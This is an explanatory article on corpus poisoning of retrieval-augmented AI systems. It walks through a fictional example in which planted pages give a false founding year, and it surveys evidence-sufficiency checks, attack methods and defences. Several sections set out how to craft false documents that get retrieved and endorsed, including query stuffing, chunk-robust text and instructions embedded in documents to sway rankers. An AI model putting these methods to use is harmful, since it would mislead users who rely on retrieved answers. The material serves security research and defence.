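# Planted evidence that passes an AI system's evidence-sufficiency checks

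## How an AI system decides it has enough evidence

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents from a private collection or the web, and a language model uses them to answer a question. RAG exists because a model's own knowledge is fixed when training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that this knowledge excludes a company's internal files and this morning's news. Searches sometimes fail to find the right documents, however, and the model will often answer anyway. Many systems therefore include an evidence-sufficiency check, which is any step that decides whether the retrieved material is good enough to answer from. If the material fails the check, the system can search again or abstain, meaning it declines to answer.

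Designers built these checks to catch bad searches, not corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds or edits documents in a collection so that a system retrieves them and answers wrongly. A planted document can be on topic, detailed and easy to read, and still be false. The checks in use measure quite different things, and whether one stops a planted document depends on what it measures.

### One question from start to finish

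Suppose someone asks an assistant when Tarnwick Instruments, a fictional maker of laboratory scales, was founded. The assistant's document collection holds one genuine page that gives the date, a local archive's history of the firm, which takes 1987 from the registration papers. It also holds product listings and job adverts that mention Tarnwick without dating it. An attacker wants the assistant to answer 1974 and has planted up to five pages with that year.

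Work starts long before the question arrives. In the common arrangement, which *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes, software extracts the text of every document and splits it into chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. When the question comes in, the same model converts it to a vector too, and the retriever returns the chunks whose vectors lie nearest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the step this way:

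R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }, for i = 1 … N

Here q is the query, D the collection of N documents, E the embedding model, σ a measure of similarity and k the number of documents returned. The formula has no term for who wrote a document or whether its contents are true. Some retrievers match exact words instead of vectors, and many systems use both methods, because word matching misses paraphrases and vectors are less dependable for rare names and identifiers. In the Tarnwick example, let k be five. Without an attack, the retriever would return the archive's page and four unhelpful pages.

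The retriever is meant to miss nothing useful. A reranker, which is a slower and more accurate model, may then reorder the five documents to put the most useful first. Some rerankers also drop documents. The remaining documents go to the generator, the language model that reads them along with the question and a set of instructions and writes the answer. By default, the system pastes the documents into the generator's prompt. The generator can write 1987 if the archive's page is in its prompt. If five planted pages are there instead, its only source for 1987 is its training data, where a small firm may never have appeared.

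The simplest systems retrieve evidence once, write an answer and stop, so a poor first search leads to a poor answer. Others add checks before retrieval, between retrieval and writing, or after the answer is written. Systems that search in rounds also need a rule for deciding whether to search again.

| Check | Input | Output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document grading | The question and one document at a time | A relevance score | Keep the documents, search the web, or do both |
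| Reflection tokens | The question, a passage and a draft sentence | Labels for relevance, support and usefulness | Retrieve or not; keep the best-scoring draft |
| Sufficient-context rating | The question and the retrieved text together | Sufficient or insufficient | Answer, search again or abstain |
| Confidence threshold | The generator's own answers | An estimated chance of being right | Answer above the threshold, abstain below it |
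| Groundedness check | The documents, the question and the finished answer | A score for support | Serve the answer, retry or abstain |
| Stopping decision | All queries and results so far | A new query, or a stop | Search again or answer |

### Grading documents and drafts

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CRAG, a method that puts a small grading model between the retriever and the generator. The grader reads the question with one document at a time, usually ten per question, and gives each document a relevance score. Two thresholds then determine which of three actions the system takes. If at least one document scores above the upper threshold, the verdict is "Correct", and the system keeps the retrieved text, cuts it into strips of a few sentences and discards the strips that score badly. If every document scores below the lower threshold,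 the verdict is "Incorrect", and the system discards the documents and searches the web. Otherwise the verdict is "Ambiguous", and the system combines the retrieved text with web results.

The label "Correct" is misleading, because the grader learned to judge whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether its claims are correct. Its positive training examples came from PopQA, a question set that records the Wikipedia page on each question's subject. Its negative examples were other passages that the retriever had returned for the same questions, similar in wording but irrelevant.

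On an ordinary collection with no attacker, the grader's verdict gives some indication of whether the system will answer correctly, but it can mislead. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) reran the method on 1,385 PopQA questions with a different generator. The system answered 78.1% of the "Correct" cases accurately, against 36.1% of the "Incorrect" ones and 19.3% of the "Ambiguous" ones before any web search. For questions about a person's religion, the grader's most frequent verdict was "Correct", yet the system got only 5.0% of them right, probably because the passages were about the right person but did not mention the religion.

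Yalavarthi also traced which words moved the score and found that names had the most effect. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score when the question was paired with Feilden's own article and lowered it when paired with a text on mitochondria. Nine hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but the training data would lead one to expect this pattern. The thresholds are also lenient. On a scale from −1 to 1, the upper threshold is 0.59 and the lower is −0.99, so an "Incorrect" verdict requires every document to score close to −1.

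CRAG uses a separate component as its grader, while *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains the generator to do the grading itself by producing four types of markers, called reflection tokens, within its text. The first indicates whether to retrieve, based on the question and the text so far. The second rates a passage as relevant or irrelevant to the question. The third uses the question, the passage and the draft sentence to rate whether the passage supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all. The fourth rates the draft's usefulness from 1 to 5, based only on the question and the draft.

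When the system retrieves, it handles several passages in parallel and drafts one sentence from each. It ranks the drafts by

f = p(yₜ | x, d, y₍<t₎) + Σ w_G · s_G

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the draft sentence yₜ given the question x, the passage d and the text before it. Each s_G is the normalised probability of the best label in one group of markers (relevant, fully supported, or a usefulness of 5), and each w_G is a weight that the developer chooses. Raising the weight on support suits factual work; lowering it suits a personal essay. The labels go back to GPT-4, whose judgements on 4,000 to 20,000 examples of each type trained a critic model, which in turn labelled the generator's training text.

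Of the four markers, only support bears on factual accuracy, and it compares a sentence with a passage. A draft that copies 1974 from a planted page is fully supported by that page.

### Sufficient context

Relevance is a loose notion. A job advert for Tarnwick is relevant to a question about Tarnwick but doesn't help date it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces relevance with a more precise notion. The retrieved text C is sufficient for a question Q exactly when the information in C makes at least one answer to Q plausible.

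"Plausible" here means an answer of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. The definition does not require knowing the true answer, and Joren and colleagues note that it allows the context to contain an incorrect one. They chose it because a deployed system has no answer key to consult when it answers, and because the reference answers in test sets are sometimes wrong.

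Under this definition, a context is sufficient if a reader could draw a plausible answer from it, whether or not the text is true. For the Tarnwick question, the archive's page alone is sufficient because it gives a plausible answer, 1987, and a planted page alone is just as sufficient because it gives another, 1974.

Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as insufficient, and they require a context with several plausible answers to include enough information to tell which one applies. A context that gives both 1987 and 1974 should therefore fail unless the text explains the difference. But this safeguard works only when the genuine page is among the retrieved documents.

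Applying the definition at scale required an automatic rater. To test candidates, the researchers hand-labelled 115 question-and-context pairs from four standard question sets, without looking at the reference answers. They deliberately made the set hard by mixing single-step and multi-step questions and adding closely related text that did not settle the question. The best rater, Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 107 of the 115 pairs (93.0%), with precision and recall both at 93.5%. Without the example, its accuracy fell to 87.0%. A smaller rater called FLAMe reached 87.8% by splitting long contexts into chunks and passing the whole context if any chunk looked sufficient, so a single good passage is enough there too. These are 2024 models, and the margin of error on a sample of 115 is around five points either way, so the figures mainly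 show that a language model can apply the definition well.

Two of the methods Joren and colleagues compared were given the true answer. One tested whether the context entails that answer and scored 82.6%. The other tested only whether the answer appears in the text and scored 80.9%. They did worse because they look for the answer in the key, and a context can be sufficient for a different answer. Joren and colleagues found such cases even with no attacker involved. When the rater passed a context but the model's answer was marked wrong, it was sometimes because the source disagreed with the answer key.

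### Confidence and groundedness

A system that abstains whenever it rates its evidence insufficient loses many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time on insufficient context, partly from memory and partly by lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. So they combined the sufficiency rating with a confidence score. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether an answer was right. For commercial models, where that many calls cost too much, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. A simple statistical model merged confidence and sufficiency into one number, and the system abstained when that number fell below a chosen threshold. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 2–10%.

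A confidence score comes from the model's own outputs, and the mere presence of documents changes those outputs. In the same experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but Joren and colleagues suspect that any context at all makes a model more likely to answer.

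Groundedness checks run after the system has generated an answer. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for building such checks, describes an answerability gate that takes the context and question before generation, and a faithfulness gate that takes the context, question and answer afterward. Each gate returns a label and a score between 0 and 1, and the system then serves the answer, retries or abstains.

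The score can come from a second language model that reads the text as a judge, a small classifier that uses the generator's internal activations, or a measure of the generator's uncertainty. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, a trained judge ranked answerable cases above unanswerable ones 95.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the best uncertainty measure and 50% for chance. Parchiev and colleagues also put judge-based gates around an assistant with long-term memory. Accuracy on the answers it served rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, and the share of answers that its evidence did not support fell from 20.2% to 9.8%, but the assistant abstained on 35.9% of questions.

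Those gains help when a model makes things up, but a groundedness check does not test whether the documents themselves are true. If the generator produced the true answer, 1987, from memory while its prompt contained only planted pages, the check would flag that answer as unsupported.

### When an agent stops searching

In an agentic system, the model chooses what to search for and when to stop. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes research agents to misleading evidence, formalizes this choice as a policy π. After t searches, π maps the history Hₜ (the question, the agent's queries and the text that came back) to a next step uₜ, which is either another query or "stop". A budget caps the number of searches. When the agent stops, it answers from whatever the history contains.

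*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scores the evidence at each turn on whether it is clear and whether it contains enough to address the question. Under its ideal policy, an agent answers when the evidence meets both criteria and otherwise keeps looking. However, a 7-billion-parameter model answered without ever having reached good evidence in 63.1% of its runs, and agents trained for search with reinforcement learning did so in 35.3% of theirs. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered on good evidence and 8.4% when they had none. The evidence rating therefore tracks accuracy loosely, and like the sufficiency definition, it does not measure whether the evidence is true.

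Some designs take part of the decision away from the agent. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a controller that estimates how useful each new result is. The controller stops the search when this estimate stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, and it can keep the agent searching when the agent would otherwise stop too soon.

There is a good case for such outside control. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had silently broken and asked them at each step whether the latest result was useful. The agents whose judgements they recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them, although it got 114 right when forced to answer at that point.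 Stopping followed the evidence for every model only when the surrounding software enforced a stop after five such verdicts. Writing the same rule into the instructions worked at most partly. A check therefore needs both a sound verdict and something that reliably acts on it. The verdicts here were nearly perfect, but the broken tool in the main experiments returned paragraphs from unrelated questions, which are much easier to spot than a false page about the right company.

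### What the attacker can do

Security researchers describe an attacker by its goals, capabilities and knowledge, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) does in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A threat model states all three, and attack results are hard to interpret without one.

The attacker usually has a specific goal. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker picks a list of questions and a wrong answer for each, and succeeds when the system adopts the wrong answer. The attacker can add only one document per question to the collection, and cannot delete or alter genuine documents or interfere with the retriever, the generator or the user's query. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which proposes a defence, allows the attacker to plant one to five documents where the system retrieves ten, and rules out access to the system's instructions or the internal state of its agents. Many papers assume an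 attacker who can only add documents. An attacker who can also edit them, as on a wiki, is stronger. How realistic these assumptions are depends on the collection. Anyone can publish on the open web, but adding to a company's internal files requires an account or some way to upload documents, and *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves open whether a given deployment would grant that access.

An attacker may have white-box, grey-box or black-box access to a component. With white-box access, the attacker knows the component's internals, especially its parameters, and can calculate in advance how a text will score. With grey-box access, the attacker has only partial knowledge. Tran and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can query the embedding service and see the vectors it returns. With black-box access, the attacker knows none of the internals and must work from general knowledge or the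 system's visible behaviour. The level of access can differ between components, since a system may pair a public retriever with a private generator.

"Black-box" also covers attackers with differing knowledge and access. The attacker in *Cordon-MAS* knows the type of retriever and the family of language model. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* uses neither the identity of the embedding model nor any output from the target system, and writes the planted text with the help of a separate language model. In the Tarnwick case, the attacker knows what people will ask and can publish up to five pages, but cannot change the archive's page or see any of the assistant's internal scores.

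The standard measure of these attacks is the attack success rate. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early attack, defines it as the fraction of targeted questions that the system answers with the attacker's chosen answer.

Many papers count successful attacks by string matching, which records a success whenever the attacker's answer appears in the output, even in a sentence such as "some pages give 1974, but this looks unreliable". Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same saved answers in two ways, using 100 questions with one planted passage each. For the undefended system, string matching counted 60 successful attacks, while a language model used as a judge classified 35 answers as endorsing the attacker's answer and 9 as uncertain. With a filtering defence called TrustRAG switched on, string matching again counted 60, while the judge counted 11. Dahal and Xiong then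 read the 20 answers in which the defence appeared to have introduced the attacker's answer, and found that in 14 of them the system had mentioned it only to question or reject it.

The attack success rate also leaves out other kinds of harm. If an assistant declines to give Tarnwick's founding year, that does not count as a successful attack, even if the assistant would have answered 1987 before the planted pages went up. Dahal and Xiong therefore run every question four ways, with and without planted text and with and without the defence, and also record abstentions and accuracy.

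## Getting planted text retrieved

A planted page has no effect until the retriever returns it. In most published tests, attackers get their pages returned easily, even when the system reads only five documents out of several million. The retriever scores texts only on their closeness to the question, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a text to match.

### How a false page comes out on top

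Once the embedding model has turned the question and the documents into vectors, the retriever needs a measure of closeness. A common one is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The dot product q · d multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

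Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions with no readable labels, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the horizontal axis measures how much a text concerns the founding of Tarnwick Instruments, and the vertical axis measures how much it concerns anything else. The question is at (1, 0). The archive's page mentions the registration in one sentence and spends the rest on premises, owners and products, so it is at (3, 4) and scores 3/5, or 0.60. A planted page that restates the question, gives 1974 as the answer and adds little else might be at (12, 5), which gives 12/13, or about 0.92. The generator receives only the top five pages, so the archive's page still reaches it if the collection contains four such planted pages, but not if it contains five.

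Some retrievers skip the division and use the dot product alone, which favours longer vectors. The planted page still ranks first here, with 12 against 3. If its vector were (1.2, 0.5), its cosine would still be 0.92, but it would lose on the dot product, 1.2 to 3.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give a real example in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The question was how many episodes are in the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, and the collection held 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The closest genuine passage, a note on how the ratings were counted, scored 1.216 and did not contain the answer. A planted passage that restated the question and gave a wrong number scored 1.406.

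This advantage does not depend on the passages being false. Su and colleagues also had a language model write truthful passages for the same questions and added five per question to the collection. With a retriever called Contriever, a truthful passage ranked first for 69% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard set built on Wikipedia, compared with 59% for a false passage when the researchers added five false ones instead. The gap was wider with another retriever, DPR, at 75% for truthful passages and 54% for false ones, perhaps because true passages look more like the text it was trained on. This tendency offers little protection, though, because when DPR returned ten passages instead of one, they included a false passage for 83% of questions.

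### From similarity alone to two conditions

Early attacks optimized planted text only for its retrieval score. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used white-box access to a retriever to alter passages word by word until they scored highly against a whole set of training questions. They then tested the passages on new questions and counted a success whenever one appeared in the top 20. With Contriever, a single passage succeeded on 84.2% of Natural Questions. Other retrievers were more resistant. With one version of DPR, 50 passages succeeded on only 18.8% of questions, but 500 passages succeeded on at least half the questions for every single-vector retriever they tested.

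These passages had serious weaknesses as a practical attack. They read as gibberish, and passages built for one retriever almost never worked on another. They failed completely against BM25, a standard word-matching retriever. The attacker also needs many sample questions, and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that the method assumes access to a complete training set. Gibberish also contains no message for the generator to repeat, but when Zhong and colleagues forced each passage to open with a fixed false message, the success rate with one passage fell to 11.7%.

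*PoisonedRAG* moved the target from the ranking to the answer. For a question Q and a chosen wrong answer R, it sets two conditions for a planted text P:

- **Retrieval:** P is among the k texts that the retriever returns for Q.
- **Generation:** the generator answers R when P is its only context.

The two conditions can conflict. A text identical to the question would rank very high but would give the generator no answer. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. A language model writes the first, a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer. In the black-box version, the second piece is the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker tunes the second piece to the retriever.

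The researchers tested three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. For each collection, they used 100 questions and planted five texts per question. The system read five texts to answer each question. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the black-box attack produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. The researchers measured these rates by string matching. They also checked the Natural Questions answers by hand and got similar rates, such as 92% for GPT-4, compared with 97% by string matching.

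They also tested each half of the attack separately. Each cell in the table shows the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, followed by the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
| Text in the style of Zhong and colleagues | 99% / 1% | 100% / 1% | 97% / 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
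| Both parts (black-box) | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

Planted text that is retrieved but makes no false claim has almost no effect. A false claim works surprisingly well even when the planted text doesn't include the question, and on HotpotQA including it was unnecessary. HotpotQA's questions combine facts from several pages, so probably few genuine passages closely match the whole question.

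The headline figures come from a setting that favors the attacker. The attacker planted five texts, which filled nearly all of the five retrieval slots, so the generator received almost no genuine evidence. An attacker who can plant only one text faces a harder task.

### Rank, effect and natural-looking text

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) compared five attacks, planting one document per question, on 3,452 questions and a collection of 361,000 passages. Two attacks not yet described here are GASLITE, which optimises for retrieval while keeping the text fluent, and Joint-GCG, which optimises for retrieval and the generator's answer together. The fifth, Qian's own, first adjusts a genuine passage on the right subject and then has a language model add a false claim in the same style.

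The comparison brings in a third aim, text that looks natural. Qian measured this by perplexity:

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here P is the probability that a language model assigns to each word given the words before it, and n is the number of words. Ordinary prose gets a low value, and the genuine passages averaged 28.4. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

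| Attack | In the top ten | Claim endorsed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847.2 |
| *PoisonedRAG* | 78.6% | 48.2% | 412.6 |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 38.6 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156.3 |
| Qian | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32.4 |

Joint-GCG had the most effect on answers, but a filter that rejects text with a perplexity above 50 caught 94.2% of its documents. The same filter caught 8.7% of Qian's. Ten human annotators judged 150 documents of each kind and flagged 83.3% of the Zhong-style documents as suspicious, 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG ones, 14.7% of Qian's and 7.3% of the genuine ones. The sample is too small to tell whether the rates for Qian's documents and genuine ones really differ.

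Qian's attack shows the same trade-off. Raising the perplexity limit from 30 to 80 increased the share of questions with the planted document in the top ten from 76.3% to 87.9%. Adding the false claim also makes a passage harder to retrieve. When Qian added the claim to the top-ranked genuine passage for each question without adjusting the passage first, only 38.2% of the resulting documents made the top ten. The retriever scores the whole passage, so even a sentence on the right subject can move the passage's vector away from the question.

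Some of each figure in the "claim endorsed" column must come from the generator or the judge rather than the attack. Documents from Qian's first stage scored 21.3% even though they carried no false claim, and the Zhong-style documents scored 38.4% here against 1% in *PoisonedRAG*. The differences between attacks are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

Qian's attack requires white-box access to a retriever, but not necessarily the target system's. Documents built for Contriever reached the top ten in five other retrievers 64.7% of the time on average, compared with near-zero transfer in 2023. The attack became somewhat less effective as the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, with the top-ten rate falling from 86.4% to 74.2% and endorsement from 59.8% to 41.5%.

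### Learning from the sources a system shows

Many assistants list their sources so that users can check an answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *The RAG Paradox* that these lists also help attackers. A list shows which sites the system draws on, some of which let anyone publish, and gives examples of text that the retriever ranked highly. Their attacker asks a question, collects the cited documents and has a language model identify which parts of the question each document reflects and how. The attacker then writes false documents that reflect the question in similar ways, without seeing any retrieval scores.

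On Natural Questions with Contriever, an average of 3.66 of Choi and colleagues' five planted documents reached the top five, compared with 4.84 of PoisonedRAG's. With GPT-4o as the generator, however, their attack succeeded on 81.8% of questions, compared with 66.1% for PoisonedRAG. They counted a success whenever the system retrieved a planted document and the response lacked the correct answer, so a refusal to answer would also count. Their documents also presented the correct answer as outdated, which probably explains much of the difference in success rates.

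When the researchers removed the step that analyses the displayed sources, the average number of planted documents in the top five fell from 3.86 to 3.19 with BM25, from 3.66 to 3.43 with Contriever, and only from 4.56 to 4.54 with BGE, a newer embedding retriever. So for embedding retrievers, an attacker gains little from studying the wording of cited pages, and knowing where to publish may matter more.

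A small live test supports that reading. The researchers posted false pages on sites that ChatGPT and Perplexity had cited. Perplexity cited the pages for 50% of ten everyday questions, and ChatGPT for 10%. For questions about invented people, about whom there was little else to find, the rates were 100% for Perplexity and 75% for ChatGPT.

### How much of the question the attacker needs to know

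Most of these experiments give the attacker the exact question, but a real attacker has to guess what users will type. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the query the attacker knew. They used 300 scientific claims from the SciFact test set and 323 health queries from the NFCorpus test set. Each set has a few thousand documents. For each query, they planted one, three or five documents containing none, some or all of its words. They counted a query as exposed if any of its planted documents reached the top ten results. Their main retriever combined BM25 with an older vector method.

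The clearest results come from the 162 SciFact queries with at least eight usable words, not counting very short and very common words. When the attacker planted five documents, two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the query, exposed 39.5% of these queries. Four words, about two fifths, exposed 89.5%. The NFCorpus figure for two words is higher, at 84.8%, but those queries average only 2.5 usable words, so two words are often the whole query.

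An attacker who knew the full query could get planted text retrieved for every SciFact query with only one document. Planting more documents mainly pushed genuine evidence out of the results. The share of queries with a relevant document in the top ten was 66.3% before the attack, 64.7% with one planted document and 54.7% with five. For a check that looks for contradictions, losing genuine evidence is more worrying than retrieving planted text.

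Word matching gave no protection here, although it had stopped the 2023 attack completely. Zhong and colleagues wanted each passage to match many different questions, while Sung and colleagues wrote each document for a single query, and a document that contains a query's own words does well on word matching. BGE-small, a modern embedding model, was exposed on 100% of queries in both sets when the planted documents contained the full query. Sung and colleagues did not repeat the partial-knowledge test on BGE-small, so the figures for two and four words apply only to the older combination. They also tested only retrieval, not how often the system's answers changed.

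### Defences at the retrieval stage

Ordinary design choices already hinder attackers. Researchers built and tested many attacks on whole passages, but most systems search smaller chunks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives in its best chunk. When PoisonedRAG's documents were cut into chunks of 128 characters (about 20 words), the median was 32%. In a full system that also reranked the chunks, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions with GPT-4o fell from 88.2% to 13.3%.

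Nie and colleagues got around that protection with documents written so that each chunk makes sense on its own, and their attack succeeded on 92.2% of questions in the same system. Larger chunks also break up less of the text, and at 512 characters the surviving similarity for PoisonedRAG's documents was already about 71%. A 30-word false passage with the question in front would fit whole in a chunk that size, so attackers may avoid much of the problem by keeping their text short.

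Another simple defence rejects documents that repeat too much of the query. Sung and colleagues tried a filter that dropped any document containing at least 95% of the query's words, giving rarer words more weight. It removed every document that copied the full query. It did little harm to ordinary search results on SciFact but halved their quality on NFCorpus, because good documents often contain every word of a short query. The filter still let through documents built from four query words for 78.0% of SciFact queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut that to 5.3% but severely degraded ordinary search results. Reordering the results for variety did not change exposure.

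*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) proposes two defences that analyse the text within a document. Both assume that an attacker has taken a document that would not normally rank highly for the question and added a small amount of text to raise its ranking.

RAGPart tries to dilute the added text. It cuts each document into N fragments, embeds each one separately and averages the vectors of every combination of k fragments. It then runs a search for each combination and keeps the documents that appear most often. With N = 5 and k = 3, there are ten combinations. Suppose a combination is compromised when it includes at least two fragments containing the attacker's additions. If two of the five fragments contain additions, three combinations are compromised and the clean ones are still the majority. If three fragments contain additions, seven combinations are compromised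 and the clean ones are no longer the majority.

RAGMask removes text that contributes too much to a document's similarity score. It retrieves more documents than the system needs, then hides one short stretch of each document at a time and recalculates the score. If hiding a stretch lowers the score by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the documents again using the remaining text.

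RAGPart and RAGMask both work well against the attacks they were built for. The researchers modified random documents unrelated to each question so that they would rank for it. On Natural Questions with Contriever, inserting the question itself got at least one such document retrieved for 78% of questions. RAGPart cut this to 3% and RAGMask to 4%. A perplexity filter would have missed these documents, whose perplexity averaged 119, compared with 143 for unaltered ones. This also suggests that the high perplexity Qian reports for PoisonedRAG does not apply to every version of the attack.

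The defences also discard good documents. With the Contriever retriever and no attack, RAGPart reduced the share of questions for which the system found at least one genuine relevant document from 78% to 54%. With a weaker retriever, ANCE, the share fell from 55% to 18%. RAGMask's losses were smaller and depended on its settings. In one test on financial questions, a strict threshold cut attack success from 95% to 7% and lowered the share of questions with a genuine document from 74% to 66%. A looser threshold kept that share at 73%, but attack success was 28%.

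The more basic limit is that both methods assume the attacker has added foreign text to the document. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a false document that is naturally close to the question, such as one that places Mount Everest in Spain. They argue that such documents have to be dealt with after retrieval, since retrievers encode only similarity of meaning. A planted page about Tarnwick's founding in 1974 has no foreign text to dilute or delete, because all of it is on the subject. Hiding the words "Tarnwick" and "founded" would lower its score, but it would also lower an honest page's score. Attackers lose little by using such documents. The false passages that *PoisonedRAG* tested without the question attached were of this kind, and they took 48% of the retrieved places on Natural Questions and 99% on HotpotQA.

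## Fooling rerankers and relevance judges

After the retriever returns a planted page, a second model often assesses it before it reaches the generator. This model processes the page and the question together, so it can reject pages that merely share words with the question. But the attacker can word the page to influence this assessment.

### Four ways to rank documents

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, distinguish four ways of ranking documents with a language model.

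| Scheme | What the model reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The question and one document | A relevance score |
| Pairwise | The question and two documents | The more relevant of the two |
| Listwise | The question and a list of documents | The whole list in a new order |
| Setwise | The question and a small set of documents | The most relevant one in the set |

In pairwise and setwise ranking, ordinary sorting software turns the model's choices into a full order. Comparing every pair among ten documents takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the software shows each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. Listwise ranking can handle all ten in one call, but the model has to write the entire order correctly. Setwise ranking is a compromise between pairwise and listwise ranking.

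Many systems also use pointwise scoring to check their own evidence. CRAG's grader does this, and a general language model can do it from written instructions. Search researchers call such a model a relevance judge and mostly use it in place of human assessors when they compare search engines. A common scale gives a passage 0 if it has nothing to do with the question, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer it, 2 if its answer is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer.

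A planted page that gives 1974 as Tarnwick's founding year earns a 3 on this scale without any tricks. Tricks help when the text is not really about the question, or when a planted page has to outrank a genuine one. If a reranker keeps only two of five documents and two planted pages rank above the archive's page, the reranker drops the only evidence for 1987.

A document can influence the model judging it because the model receives its instructions, the question and the documents as one text. As a result, *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng et al., 2025) argues, the model may fail to separate a document's content from its own instructions, and may abandon its original instructions when others conflict with them. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into the document. Another attack uses no instructions and instead fills the document with signs of relevance, such as words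 from the question.

### Judges err on the generous side

Even when nobody is attacking them, relevance judges tend to overrate passages, which works in an attacker's favour. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, compared four small open models with human assessors on queries from the 2019 and 2020 rounds of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. On a yes-or-no scale, the models rated 19–45% of passages higher than the humans did and 2–11% lower.

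The models were about as confident in these mistakes as in their correct judgments. On the 2019 queries, Qwen3-8B assigned an average probability of 97.7% to its "relevant" labels when they were correct and 97.6% when they were wrong. A system that accepts its grader's labels only above some confidence threshold would therefore accept both.

Comparing passages helped only partly. When Yu and colleagues paired a top-rated passage with an irrelevant one, the models changed their choice in nearly a third of cases after the passages' order was swapped. When a model kept its choice, it was right 85–93% of the time across all pairs. Expanding a passage without changing its meaning raised the scores of passages that had started low, and summarising passages lowered their scores, so padding may help a weak page.

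### Query words in worthless text

Web spammers have long stuffed pages with popular search terms. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested whether this works on relevance judges. They gave nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, irrelevant passages that should have scored 0. For each of 53 queries, they made one passage of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English. They also used real passages that both the model and a human assessor had rated irrelevant, 50 for each combination of model and instructions. They then inserted the query into the passages at random, either whole or as separate, scattered words.

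They summarised the results as mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. Because the correct score is always 0 here, the error is simply the average score:

MAE = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A judge that gave 3 to a quarter of the passages and 0 to the rest would have an error of 0.75.

With the shortest of three sets of instructions, GPT-4 gave the top score to about 26% (roughly 14 of 53) of the random-word passages that contained the whole query. It did this less often with the longer instructions, one set of which asked for an explanation. GPT-4o, a later model, was rarely fooled by the random-word passages. Every model made more errors on the real passages, though GPT-4's errors there were smaller, mostly scores of 1. GPT-4 agreed with human assessors about as well as humans agreed with each other, so a judge with a good average record can still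 have this weakness.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested the same short instructions on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B and found almost no effect. When they put the query at the start of a random passage, GPT-4o never gave a score of 2 or 3, and Llama did so 1.4% of the time.

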